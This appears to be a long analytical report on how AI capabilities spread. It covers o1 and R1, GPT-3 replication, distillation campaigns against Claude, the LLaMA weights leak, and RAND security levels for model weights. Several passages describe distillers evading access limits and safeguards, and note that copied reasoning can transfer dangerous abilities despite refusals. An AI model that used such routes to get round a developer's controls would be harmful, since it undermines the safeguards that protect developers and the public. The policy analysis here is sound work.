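The 1977 method, which is nearly the same as Cocks's, is simple enough to show with small numbers. The receiver multiplies two primes, 3 and 11, and publishes the product, 33, along with an exponent, which here is also 3. To send the message 4, the sender calculates 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The receiver raises 31 to the power 7, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. The receiver used the two primes to find the 7, which works because 3 × 7 is 21, one more than (3 − 1) × (11 − 1). An eavesdropper who could split 33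 into 3 and 11 could find the 7 too, but nobody knows a practical way to split the product with ordinary computers when the primes have hundreds of digits.

A secret this short is hard to keep for long because it needs no factory or years of practice, and anyone who asks the right question may find it. When Diffie and Hellman published the question in 1976, Rivest, Shamir and Adleman answered it within about a year. At GCHQ the same step took more than three years, although Cocks needed only an evening once he heard the problem. Secrecy may have delayed GCHQ's progress, because so few people could work on the question.

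The chance of rediscovery depends heavily on the number of people looking. If each of n rival groups has a chance p of making the discovery in any year, independently of the others, then:

Chance that someone finds it this year = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If two groups each have a 5% chance of making a discovery in a given year, the chance that at least one succeeds that year is just under 10%, and the average wait is about ten years. With ten groups, the chance is 40% and the wait is two and a half years. If news that the discovery is possible doubles each group's chance to 10%, the wait for ten groups falls to about a year and a half. Real groups often share the same training and assumptions, so ten of them may take longer than ten independent groups would.

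Independent discovery is common. In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made separately. But their list can't show what share of secrets others would soon find, because it leaves out discoveries that only one person made.

Some cryptographic secrets lasted much longer than GCHQ's. By 1974, designers at IBM knew about differential cryptanalysis, a way of attacking a code by studying how small changes in a message alter the coded version. They made a new American encryption standard resistant to it and kept the technique secret at the government's request. Academic researchers published it around 1990, about sixteen years later. The standard had been public throughout, but outsiders couldn't tell why IBM had designed it that way.

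### What enforced secrecy costs

During the Second World War, the American patent office could order inventors to keep their inventions secret and could suspend their applications. It issued more than 11,000 such orders, covering about one application in 25. Inventors had no right of appeal and risked two years in prison for disclosing their inventions. At the end of November 1945, the office lifted nearly all the orders at once.

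Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used that date to measure the effects of secrecy. An invention from 1940 could have stayed secret for five years, and one from 1945 for only a few months. He compared secret patents with others from the same year and technical field, then checked whether the difference changed with the length of secrecy. He found that longer secrecy made it less likely that anyone would build on an invention. He estimated that, among firms without wartime research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited later than those filed in 1940.

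Most of the missing citations would have come from patents filed three or four years after the original. Later inventors cited long-secret and briefly secret patents at similar rates, so the ideas were not permanently forgotten. Gross found no such loss of citations for government research contractors, who could ask for permission to share secret inventions with trusted suppliers. This suggests that controlled sharing can prevent some of the loss, although contractors differed from other firms in many ways.

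Firms with a high proportion of secret applications were also more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest among small firms and those without government contracts. Some firms may have kept inventing and relied on trade secrets instead. Gross thought it more likely that they did less research, because a switch to trade secrets would have been more pronounced among large firms than small ones.

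He also searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for technical words that first appeared in the titles of wartime patents. About 10% of the words from patents that officials had never considered for secrecy were in the catalogues. Almost none of the words from secret patents appeared in 1944 or 1946, but by 1949 there was no clear difference between the two groups. The secrecy orders had apparently kept some products off the market for several years.

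In return, the policy seems to have kept the inventions out of public view. New words from the titles of secret patents became much more common in books and other patents only after the office lifted the orders in 1945. But foreign governments could still have known about inventions that American books didn't mention. Gross excluded the Manhattan Project's patents. If he had included them, the bomb might have looked like a well-kept secret before Hiroshima, even though Soviet intelligence had thousands of pages about it.

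The Manhattan Project's security had a similar weakness. Groves worried that Congress would discover the cost and cut off the money, and his staff focused more on preventing indiscretions than on finding disloyal employees. The FBI and army intelligence, which disliked each other, shared responsibility for catching spies. The project hid its existence from the American public much more successfully than it hid its designs from the Soviet Union.

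Secrecy rules can also outlast the emergency that produced them. Congress replaced the wartime patent law with a permanent one in 1951. The patent office now uses it sparingly, and issued 1,171 new secrecy orders among 5.8 million applications between 2005 and 2015. Private firms seem reluctant to adopt similar restrictions even after a theft. Kao and Tadepalli found no sign that victims of espionage patented less with foreign inventors or shared less knowledge in other ways, which puzzled them given the losses. Some firms may believe they would lose even more by restricting their researchers, but the study can't show whether they are right.

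### What makes a secret last

Secrets last longest when few people are competent to find them. GCHQ's mathematicians had few academic rivals in the early 1970s and still kept their lead for only two to six years. In the survey of American industries, six to ten firms were usually capable of copying a typical innovation, about twice as many as for a major one. Large research organisations also learn faster. Adams and colleagues found shorter citation lags in firms that spent more on research, even within the same industry.

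Selling a product shortens the life of the secret behind it, but how much depends on what a buyer can learn from it. Managers in the survey rated taking a product apart 4.8 out of 7 as a way to learn about the product and 4.1 as a way to learn how it was made. Romans bought Chinese silk for centuries without learning how to make it, since they could learn little about silkworms from the finished cloth. According to Kao and Tadepalli, monks stole the method in the sixth century.

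Staff who change employers can take skills that documents don't contain. In the nineteenth century, American chemical companies caught up with the leading firms by hiring German chemists, who brought trade secrets with them. Employees can also share knowledge without changing jobs. In *Cooperation Between Rivals*, a study of American steel minimills (relatively small steelworks), managers at all four of the largest firms said they traded production know-how. Two of those firms did major development work and the other two did minor work, so each had something to offer in exchange. A company that refuses to share may keep its secret for longer but lose access to what its rivals know.

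The need for expensive equipment can keep others from reproducing a technology after the idea has leaked. A government that had the complete plans for an atomic bomb still needed reactors, factories and ore, while a mathematician could test the idea of public-key cryptography with a pencil. Secrets at AI laboratories leak sooner because staff change employers and the products are visible, but few groups have enough computing equipment to train a leading model from a leaked idea.

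## How ideas leave the laboratory that found them

An idea about AI can leave a laboratory through a published paper, a conversation between friends, an employee who changes jobs, or a stolen file. A company that launches a product also shows its rivals that such a product can be built. Even if a laboratory closes all these routes, someone else may have the same idea.

### What OpenAI gave away with o1

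On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a language model trained to reason at length before it answers. Rivals knew at once that such a model was possible. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls this a "four minute mile" effect, after the running record, in which other laboratories realise they can make the same breakthrough and put great effort into repeating it.

OpenAI also revealed the outline of its method. Its announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), describes using large-scale reinforcement learning to improve the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem. Graphs showed scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American school students, rising steadily with more training and more time to think. A rival could conclude that putting more compute into this approach would probably improve results. OpenAI also published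 a few examples of the model's reasoning.

OpenAI did not explain the training algorithm, the choice of practice problems or how it graded answers. It also hid the raw reasoning from customers, who saw only a summary, and cited competitive advantage and safety as reasons. If developers never train a model's reasoning to look acceptable, they may be able to read it for signs that the model is manipulating someone, but then the reasoning may not be fit to show customers. Customers could still see how long the hidden reasoning was, and *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show* (2024) used those lengths to study how the model worked.

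Outsiders tried to guess the rest. In *Scaling of Search and Learning*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2024) started from OpenAI's remark about reinforcement learning and drew up a plan for reproducing o1, with search through possible solutions as one of its four main parts. *O1 Replication Journey* (2024) describes an attempt, made "with limited information", to build trees of possible reasoning steps and networks to score the reasoning. By December, *o1-Coder* (2024) listed nine public projects that analysed or imitated o1 and six company releases, including an early version of DeepSeek's R1.

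When rivals learn that a model has a new ability, they learn that the ability is within reach. A laboratory can prevent this kind of leak only by keeping the model's existence secret, which means not selling it. Safety researchers can cause the same leak by reporting that an unreleased model has a dangerous new ability.

### What DeepSeek had to find out for itself

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released R1 on 20 January 2025, just over four months after o1-preview. The table compares R1 with o1-preview and the stronger o1. OpenAI announced o1's scores on the same day as o1-preview, before releasing o1 itself. Each company tested its own models, so small differences mean little, and the programming contests may have been run under different conditions.

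| Test | o1-preview | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 44.6% | 74.4% | 79.8% |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 1,258 | 1,673 | 2,029 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 73.3% | 77.3% | 71.5% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 92.3% | 90.8% | 90.8% |

OpenAI had kept improving its models. In DeepSeek's own test on the 2025 AIME problems, which appeared after R1's training, R1 scored 75% and a December version of o1 scored 80%.

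*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on the model, describes the details that OpenAI had left out. DeepSeek started with a large general model that it had already trained and set it problems whose answers a program could check. For each problem the model wrote 16 answers, and the program rewarded the correct ones. An algorithm called GRPO, which DeepSeek's researchers had invented, then compared each answer with the rest of its group:

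Advantage of an answer = (its reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the model more likely to write answers like the right ones. The usual algorithm needs a second network, often as large as the model itself, to predict rewards partway through an answer. GRPO doesn't use this second network, which saves memory and compute.

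An experimental version called R1-Zero improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME during a stage of training that gave it no human-written examples of reasoning to imitate. It began to check its own work and try other approaches without being taught to. Its reasoning was hard to read and switched between English and Chinese, so DeepSeek added more training to produce R1.

DeepSeek also tried several approaches that failed, which OpenAI's announcement did not help it avoid. It tried rewarding each step of the reasoning, but steps were hard to define and check, and the model learned to exploit the network that scored them. It tried a search method inspired by the game-playing system AlphaGo, but a text can continue in vastly more ways than a chess game, and repeated rounds of search and training did not keep improving the model. Training smaller models, with 7 billion and 16 billion weights, produced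 no meaningful gains on AIME. In terms of the earlier example of two rival laboratories, Alder and Birch, DeepSeek received the news and a rough idea but had to acquire most of the know-how itself.

Know-how mattered even more because the final training step was cheap. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, training R1 cost about $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million for the model DeepSeek started with. A company that already had a comparable model could have afforded this step many times over, but it would have needed to know how to do it.

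It is harder to say how much time the announcement saved DeepSeek, because the company may already have had the main idea. It reported a similar experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, a model released in August 2024. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. The paper's wording could mean that DeepSeek ran this experiment before o1-preview came out, or only that the starting model predates it. If DeepSeek ran it earlier, the announcement mostly gave the company confidence to repeat it on a much larger scale.

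DeepSeek may also have benefited from OpenAI's models. The web pages it used to train its starting model contained many answers written by those models, though DeepSeek says it did not include them deliberately.

The four months also understate OpenAI's lead, since OpenAI must have had a working model for some time before announcing it. *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports hearsay that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of the announcement. A laboratory with plenty of chips and a strong model of its own would have had less left to do than most.

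### A near-copy of AlphaFold 2

Academics with modest resources came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within about seven months. They knew that it compared a protein with related ones, that it used attention (a technique for working out which parts of the input bear on one another), and that a single network handled every step from the protein's sequence to its structure. They also knew that the part of the network that built the structure worked however the protein was rotated. They didn't know the exact design or the training methods, which DeepMind published on 15 July 2021, the same day the academics published their own system, RoseTTAFold.

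On proteins from an international prediction contest, RoseTTAFold scored about 80% and AlphaFold 2 about 90% on a measure of how closely predictions matched the true shapes. The comparison is not exact, because Epoch AI read these scores off a published graph and estimated that RoseTTAFold used about half as much compute. Still, withholding details seems to have preserved part of DeepMind's lead in quality, but not to have stopped others from developing a similar capability.

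RoseTTAFold trained for four weeks on 64 processors, which a university could obtain, so academics who had only an outline of AlphaFold 2 could act on it.

### How GPT-3 spread

OpenAI published far more about GPT-3, but it took longer for anyone to replicate it. Ben Cottier studied how GPT-3 and similar models spread in a 2022 project for Rethink Priorities. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after GPT-3's publication. Meta made the first successful deliberate copy, OPT-175B, and published it after 23 months. Cottier's cost estimates are very uncertain. The total for GPT-3, for example, could be from $15 million to $130 million.

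| | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | OPT-175B (Meta) |
|---|---|---|
| Published | May 2020 | May 2022 |
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| Compute including experiments | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Meta's copy was cheaper partly because newer chips were up to six times as efficient, and partly because other researchers had published useful methods and software. Cottier found that compute was the main obstacle for followers, followed by expertise in training large models, while data and ideas were much smaller obstacles. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, also set out to replicate GPT-3 but had not succeeded by late 2022, even though a cloud company let it use chips for free. As far as Cottier could tell, every comparable model in those two years came from a technology company with more than $10 million, sometimes working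 with a university or a government body.

Meta's timetable suggests that the need for compute and expertise does not fully explain the 23-month gap. According to *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, another part of Cottier's project, Meta took only 78 days to produce a trained model, then about four months to publish it. More than 16 months had therefore passed before Meta began. Starting sooner would have cost more, but a company of Meta's size could have afforded it.

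DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and chips to build a model like GPT-3, but they weren't convinced it would be worth the money. Cottier guessed that knowing about GPT-3 sped up their work by about six months, with a plausible range of one to eighteen. Publicity was also the most important accelerating factor across the cases he studied. Excitement about GPT-3 surged only after OpenAI had published the paper, when people with access to the model began posting demonstrations on Twitter. The paper had already explained the method, so the demonstrations mainly gave other developers a reason to use it.

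Withholding one part of the work may not help for long if others publish a substitute. OpenAI did not release the software it had used to train GPT-3. Researchers at the chip company NVIDIA had to spend time solving the same problems, but they published their code, Megatron-LM, and Meta, EleutherAI and the Israeli company AI21 Labs all built on it. A graduate student who had replicated GPT-2, the預decessor of GPT-3, said that with an earlier version of Megatron-LM and enough money, "a high school student could do it". Cottier calls this a diffusion cascade, in which each published tool, data set or smaller model makes the next copy easier. A laboratory trying to stop one would have to hold back its tools and data as well as the model, and persuade other laboratories to do the same.

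### Conversation and hiring

Researchers at different companies know one another, and Cottier suspected that information sometimes passed between them before publication. A journalist appears to have described DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, or an early version of it, eleven months before OpenAI announced it. In conversation, a researcher can reveal that something works, explain the idea behind it and warn about what to avoid. Laboratories can limit such leaks by telling fewer of their own staff, but this slows the work. Few people record gossip, so nobody has measured how much it contributes to the spread of ideas.

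Hiring can transfer tacit knowledge that a paper or conversation would leave out. Cottier estimated that a developer with about $10 million for compute could replicate GPT-3 with around four people who had a combined two years' experience training language models with at least a billion weights. A developer with only $2 million would have needed skills and equipment found in just three to seven leading laboratories, because a small budget allows few failed runs. A few well-chosen recruits could therefore remove the second-largest obstacle Cottier identified, and their skill would reduce the largest, compute.

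The evidence on how often researchers move is patchy. *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that people often leave companies with a lot of compute for ones with less, for example from OpenAI to France's Mistral AI, but that many also move the other way, especially from universities into industry. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. DeepSeek has still retained its staff well. A revised version of its R1 paper marks contributors who have left the team, and none of the 18 core contributors is marked.

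Cottier's interviews show how hard it is to isolate the effect of one researcher changing labs. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher, moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019. He told Cottier that colleagues there had started building larger language models soon after he joined, partly to use them in safety research, and that GPT-3 later "did add an organizational push". DeepMind could have got the idea from its own staff, new recruits, rumours or published papers, and Cottier could not separate these influences.

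Higher pay may persuade people to stay, but a laboratory can't easily force them to. California, where many leading American laboratories are based, generally doesn't enforce contracts that bar employees from joining a competitor.

### Theft

The law forbids departing employees to take trade secrets with them, but an engineer may remember a setting that took months to find, and it can be hard to say whether that knowledge is the engineer's skill or the employer's property. Copied files are easier to trace. American prosecutors accused Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing the company's AI trade secrets. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued OpenAI over trade secrets it said former employees had taken there.

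A thief can pass on everything a company has written down, from failed experiments to finished code, as fast as the files can be copied. Companies can make this harder by restricting access to sensitive files and watching for unusual downloads, but these measures offer less protection against a trusted employee who needs the files for work.

Court cases are a poor guide to how much theft speeds up AI, because they include only the thefts that someone noticed and chose to pursue. Cottier left espionage out of his study because it did not seem to have contributed to the spread of models like GPT-3. With so much published, there was less reason to steal. As laboratories publish less, their remaining secrets become more valuable to a thief, so the record from 2020 to 2022 may understate the risk now.

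### If nobody had told them

A laboratory can't stop outsiders from having the same idea, but it can avoid alerting them to it. Cottier estimated that if OpenAI hadn't published its papers on GPT-3 and on the predictable gains from larger models, another developer would have made an equivalent discovery about six months later, with a range of one to eighteen months.

He also combined trends in training compute with one researcher's opinion to estimate that GPT-3 appeared eleven months earlier than people in the field would have expected. This was probably because OpenAI was willing to spend more than anyone else at the time. Some competitors could have built the model but had not thought it worthwhile, and they needed only a reason to try.

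Others would probably also have found o1's method on their own, since researchers had already published most of its ingredients. They had known since 2022 that models solved more problems when they wrote out their reasoning, and they already used reinforcement learning to train language models. Nobody seems to have estimated how long it would have taken others to combine the two successfully without OpenAI's announcement.

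### What leaders learn from followers

DeepSeek published R1's weights, its training method and an account of its failed attempts. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, one of its peer reviewers, said the company had "basically showed its hand" (Science News, *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models doesn’t provide all*). Others quickly built on the work. According to *A Survey on (M)LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2025), a project called Logic-RL reproduced R1-Zero's tendency to stop and reconsider its work in a model with only 7 billion weights, a size at which DeepSeek's early attempts had failed. Another project used a similar method on a 3-billion-weight model that could also interpret images.

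When a follower publishes a more efficient method, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic can use it too and run it on far more chips, so the discovery may not bring the follower any closer to them. Staff who move to richer companies also take their ideas with them. For these reasons, *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that copying ideas is probably not enough to make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute. It also notes that MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers, spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which they would have little reason to do if leaks had already given them all the knowledge they needed.

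Economists have tried to measure how much companies in general gain from one another's research. In one study that Epoch AI cites, a firm's market value rose by 2% to 3% when other firms working on similar technology increased their research spending by 10%. Market value is an indirect measure of technical progress, but the result suggests that companies benefit from their competitors' research.

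A leak can therefore speed up the laboratory it came from. Suppose Alder's idea reaches Birch, which finds how to get the same result with half the compute and publishes the method. Alder can then use that method to build a more powerful system than its compute would otherwise have allowed. If Alder was the laboratory most likely to build a dangerous AI, the leak has brought forward the date when it might do so, even though Birch never caught up.

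## How finished models are copied, released or stolen

A follower can gain a capability without understanding the idea behind it. It can train its own model to imitate a stronger model's answers, or it can obtain the stronger model's weights if the developer releases them, an insider leaks them or a thief steals them.

### Learning from a stronger model's answers

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A follower sends the teacher many requests, saves the replies and trains the student to predict them. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller versions that cost less to run.

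In the original form of the technique, from 2015, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability and then choosing one. Training adjusts the student to reduce this quantity, summed over all the possible words:

Error = −Σ (teacher's probability for a word) × log(student's probability for that word)

The error is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who writes that newsletter, points out that companies selling access to closed models don't reveal enough for outsiders to do this. Outsiders have to learn from the words alone:

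Error = −log(student's probability for the word the teacher wrote)

Suppose the teacher would call a certain day "warm" 70% of the time and "hot" 30% of the time. One reply contains only one of those words, but 1,000 replies will contain about 700 "warm" and 300 "hot", and a student trained on them will learn probabilities close to the teacher's. A follower who sees only the words can therefore get much the same information as one who sees the probabilities, but needs far more replies.

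A reply to a hard problem can also include the steps that led to the answer. The teacher may have needed thousands of failed attempts to learn which steps lead to a solution, but the student trains mostly on steps that succeeded. In the earlier example of two rival laboratories, Birch could collect the reports that Alder's model writes about flawed programs and train its own model to write similar ones, without knowing which of Alder's four approaches had worked.

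DeepSeek did this openly with R1, the reasoning model it had trained largely by trial and error. It used R1's answers to train several smaller models, most of them from Alibaba's Qwen family. Epoch AI compared the results. For R1, the table counts only the 37 billion weights the model uses for any one word.

| Model | Weights in use | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (school mathematics) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
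|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen copy | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen copy | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen copy | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen copy | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest copy does well at school mathematics but has little of R1's ability in science. It scored 33.8% on GPQA, which is not much better than the 25% expected from guessing among four choices. A small network can store fewer facts, however many of R1's replies it is trained on. Some of the copies' ability must have come from Qwen's own training, so the scores overstate what R1's replies added.

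Distillation also can't replace all of a follower's own reinforcement learning. That training depends on the student model's own attempts at each problem, because they show which of its habits lead to mistakes. A follower that wants a leading reasoning model therefore still needs practice problems, software to check the answers and enough chips to generate millions of attempts.

### The accusations of 2026

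In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of copying its Claude models on an industrial scale. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. It said the three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to obtain more than 16 million exchanges, each a request and a reply. They mostly wanted Claude's skill at reasoning, programming and using software tools.

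Anthropic said it had used account and network records to link each campaign to a company with high confidence. In some cases, other firms had seen the same activity. MiniMax's campaign was still running when Anthropic found it. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

OpenAI made a similar complaint that month, telling a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had evaded its access limits to harvest outputs, according to Just Security.

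The alleged scale then grew. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* describes a mid-2026 accusation against Alibaba that covered 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. By September, Anthropic had named seven Chinese developers in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

| Developer | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
|---|---|---|
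| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure |
| SenseTime | Not named | No figure |

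These counts are a poor measure of how much each developer learned, because they cover different periods and the developers used the exchanges in different ways. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's replies and kept exchanges for training. In one ten-day period, Zhipu used most of its exchanges to tidy up text it had already collected. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, so banning its accounts would not have stopped it.

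Moonshot's release of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 turned the matter into a diplomatic dispute. American officials threatened investigations and sanctions. China's Ministry of Commerce replied that the accusations lacked evidence and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It also argued that Chinese models appeared too soon after American ones for copying to explain them, according to the translation in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. The short gap is weak evidence against copying, because distillation is quick. If Anthropic's account is right, MiniMax needed only a day to start distilling a new model.

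American agencies went further than Anthropic. A joint September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), described distillation as the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy and said the Chinese government probably knew about it. As part of its evidence, the advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025 and OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until that August, so GPT-5 can't have been used to train the original R1. The agencies may have had later versions of DeepSeek's models in mind. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reported that China warned of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models.

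The agencies also advised American companies to share information about suspicious accounts and to subtly alter their replies to suspected distillers. Altered replies would make the copied data less useful, but a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing why.

On 12 October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new safeguards had cut the data taken by distillers by around 90% to 99%. The company put the false alarm rate below 0.1%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. If a 90% cut applied evenly to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, about 15 million would remain, nearly as many as Anthropic had attributed to all three companies in February. Anthropic also can't easily count conversations that a reseller records and sells.

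Distillers can also switch to a less protected teacher model. Anthropic says that before releasing GLM 5.3, Zhipu tried to copy the computer security skills of Claude Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model. It says Fable's safeguards foiled the attempt, so Zhipu turned to an older Claude model and to another American company's leading model. GLM 5.3 later built working attacks on Firefox in Epoch AI's experiment, though nobody has shown how much of that skill came from distillation.

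### How much distillation helps

Anson Ho of Epoch AI guesses that distillation can let a trailing developer reach the same performance with several times less compute. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute might then perform as if it had a third or a half as much as the leader.

Ho's evidence is mixed. Matching the Qwen copies' GPQA scores by ordinary means would take several times as much initial training, while matching their MATH scores would take hundreds of times as much or more, so the saving depends heavily on the test. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as much text, but distillation was only one part of its training and so accounts for only part of that saving. People comparing GPT-5 with GPT-5-mini, which OpenAI presumably distilled from a larger model, preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time, though GPT-5-mini did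 much worse on some other tests.

Lambert thinks distillation matters less. In February, he wrote in Interconnects that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to have a noticeable effect. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per exchange, he estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax together had taken 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. He thought this much text could meaningfully improve the later stages of training. But it might not, because learning from a stronger model sometimes gives worse results, for reasons researchers don't understand.

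Kimi K3 strengthened his view. It came third in one widely used ranking of all models, and Interconnects concluded that distillation had contributed to it "at most to a relatively small degree". Moonshot reported that changes to K3's design and training made it about 2.5 times as efficient to train as its predecessor, and copying another model's answers can't explain that gain.

The ranking alone proves less, because a student model can overtake its teacher. Lambert noted this himself in a February article, adding that Anthropic's smaller Sonnet model had once been ahead of the larger Opus, partly because Anthropic had distilled it so well. The NSA, CISA and FBI also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3. Fable 5 appeared only about five weeks before K3, so its answers could have affected only the last stages of K3's training.

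Reinforcement learning now takes up a growing share of training, and people also disagree about whether it makes distillation more valuable. The technology writer Ben Thompson argues that it does, because a follower can have a leading model grade its student model's attempts at problems. Lambert and Brand, in *Open models recap*, reply that a large training run may involve 20 million to 40 million attempts, and that using a leading model to grade them all would be very slow and expensive. They seem right about grading, but a leading model can also write practice problems, and Anthropic listed this among the distillers' aims. A student can attempt the same problem many times, so a follower would need only tens of thousands of problems.

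The figures Anthropic published in September, after Lambert had made both of his estimates, also weaken his case. On his assumption about the length of an exchange, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would be between 1.5 trillion and 3.8 trillion tokens, about nine times his February estimate for Moonshot and MiniMax. Anthropic says its experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It also found that a student could become more capable in biology and computer security even if the copied exchanges contained little about either. If so, refusing dangerous questions won't fully prevent a dangerous ability from being copied, because a student that learns to reason better in general also gains part of that ability.

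A company could settle the question by training the same model with and without the copied replies. Lambert and Brand doubt that any company will publish such a comparison, because the company would have to reveal how it got the replies. As an indirect test, they point out that anyone can distil an open-weight model such as K3 or Zhipu's GLM. If distillation were enough, other developers would easily have caught up with these models, but they have not. This is strong evidence against the agencies' claim that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development. It is compatible with Ho's estimate, because a follower that needs several times less compute still needs a lot of it, and needs people who know how to use it.

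### Releasing the weights

A follower that receives the weights gets the whole model, including abilities that nobody thought to ask about, and can study or retrain it without the developer's knowledge. It can also distil the model using its full output probabilities, and the developer can't stop this by banning an account.

Neither the developer nor a government can undo a release. According to Interconnects, American officials have considered discouraging companies from using Chinese open-weight models, or making companies that do so liable for security breaches. Such rules could stop American companies from using a model, but they wouldn't remove it from computers abroad, and criminals could ignore them.

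A large model still takes money to run. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and Lambert and Brand say it needs a whole server of advanced Nvidia chips just to load. A company or government can afford that more easily than Cedar, the five-person group without a data centre in the earlier example. The cost of running a model offers less protection as chips improve and as people distil the model into smaller ones.

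Developers' willingness to release weights also changes with their business plans. Meta's chief executive argued for open models in 2024, but the company later moved towards closed ones. Baidu moved towards open models after R1. Interconnects suggests that Chinese developers first released weights to attract users and feedback, especially in California. When several developers have a capability, any one of them can make it openly available by releasing weights.

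### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023, Meta released the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 billion to 65 billion weights, only to researchers who applied and agreed not to use them commercially. Within about a week, someone had posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. Meta sent takedown requests, but copies kept circulating, and hobbyists were soon running the smallest model on laptops.

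So many people already had the files that the leak didn't require a break-in at Meta. If 1,000 people hold a copy and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing it on, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. Vetting applicants more carefully would reduce the risk, as would letting researchers use the model on Meta's own machines instead of sending them the files.

LLaMA also showed how well weights and distillation work together. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University, who had obtained the smallest model legitimately, trained it on 52,000 examples generated with one of OpenAI's models. For less than $600, they turned a model that only continued text into one that followed instructions. Training LLaMA itself would have cost them far more.

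### Stealing the weights

To steal a closed model, a thief has to get its weights out of the developer's systems. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo and colleagues for the research institute RAND, proposes five security levels, each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the last.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough resources of such an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | A few days and $1,000 |
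| 2 | One professional | A few weeks and $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal group or an insider | Ten experts, several months and $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state's routine operation | A hundred experts, a year and $10 million |
| 5 | A leading state's top-priority operation | A thousand experts, several years and $1 billion |

The RAND team recommended keeping the weights on a few closely monitored systems, giving fewer people access to them, and preparing for disloyal employees. It thought developers would need government help to reach the fifth level. Moving towards that level slows research, because engineers need to use the weights every day.

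The public learns about AI laboratories' security mainly from the laboratories themselves. When Anthropic tightened its protection in May 2025, it described more than 100 controls, including a second person's approval for access to the weights and limits on how fast data can leave its systems. It said this level of protection did not cover the most sophisticated attackers, such as a state that had recruited an employee. Outsiders can learn from such statements which attackers a company is trying to stop, but not whether it would succeed.

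Limiting outgoing data works against theft of the weights because the files are large. At one byte per weight, a model the size of K3 fills 2.8 terabytes. A thief could send that over an ordinary fast connection, at 125 megabytes a second, in a little over six hours. At one megabyte a second it would take 32 days, which gives the security team much longer to notice. The limit does almost nothing against distillation, because distillation uses the replies that the company sells.

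### Comparing the routes

| Route | What the recipient gets | What it costs the recipient | Whether the developer can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
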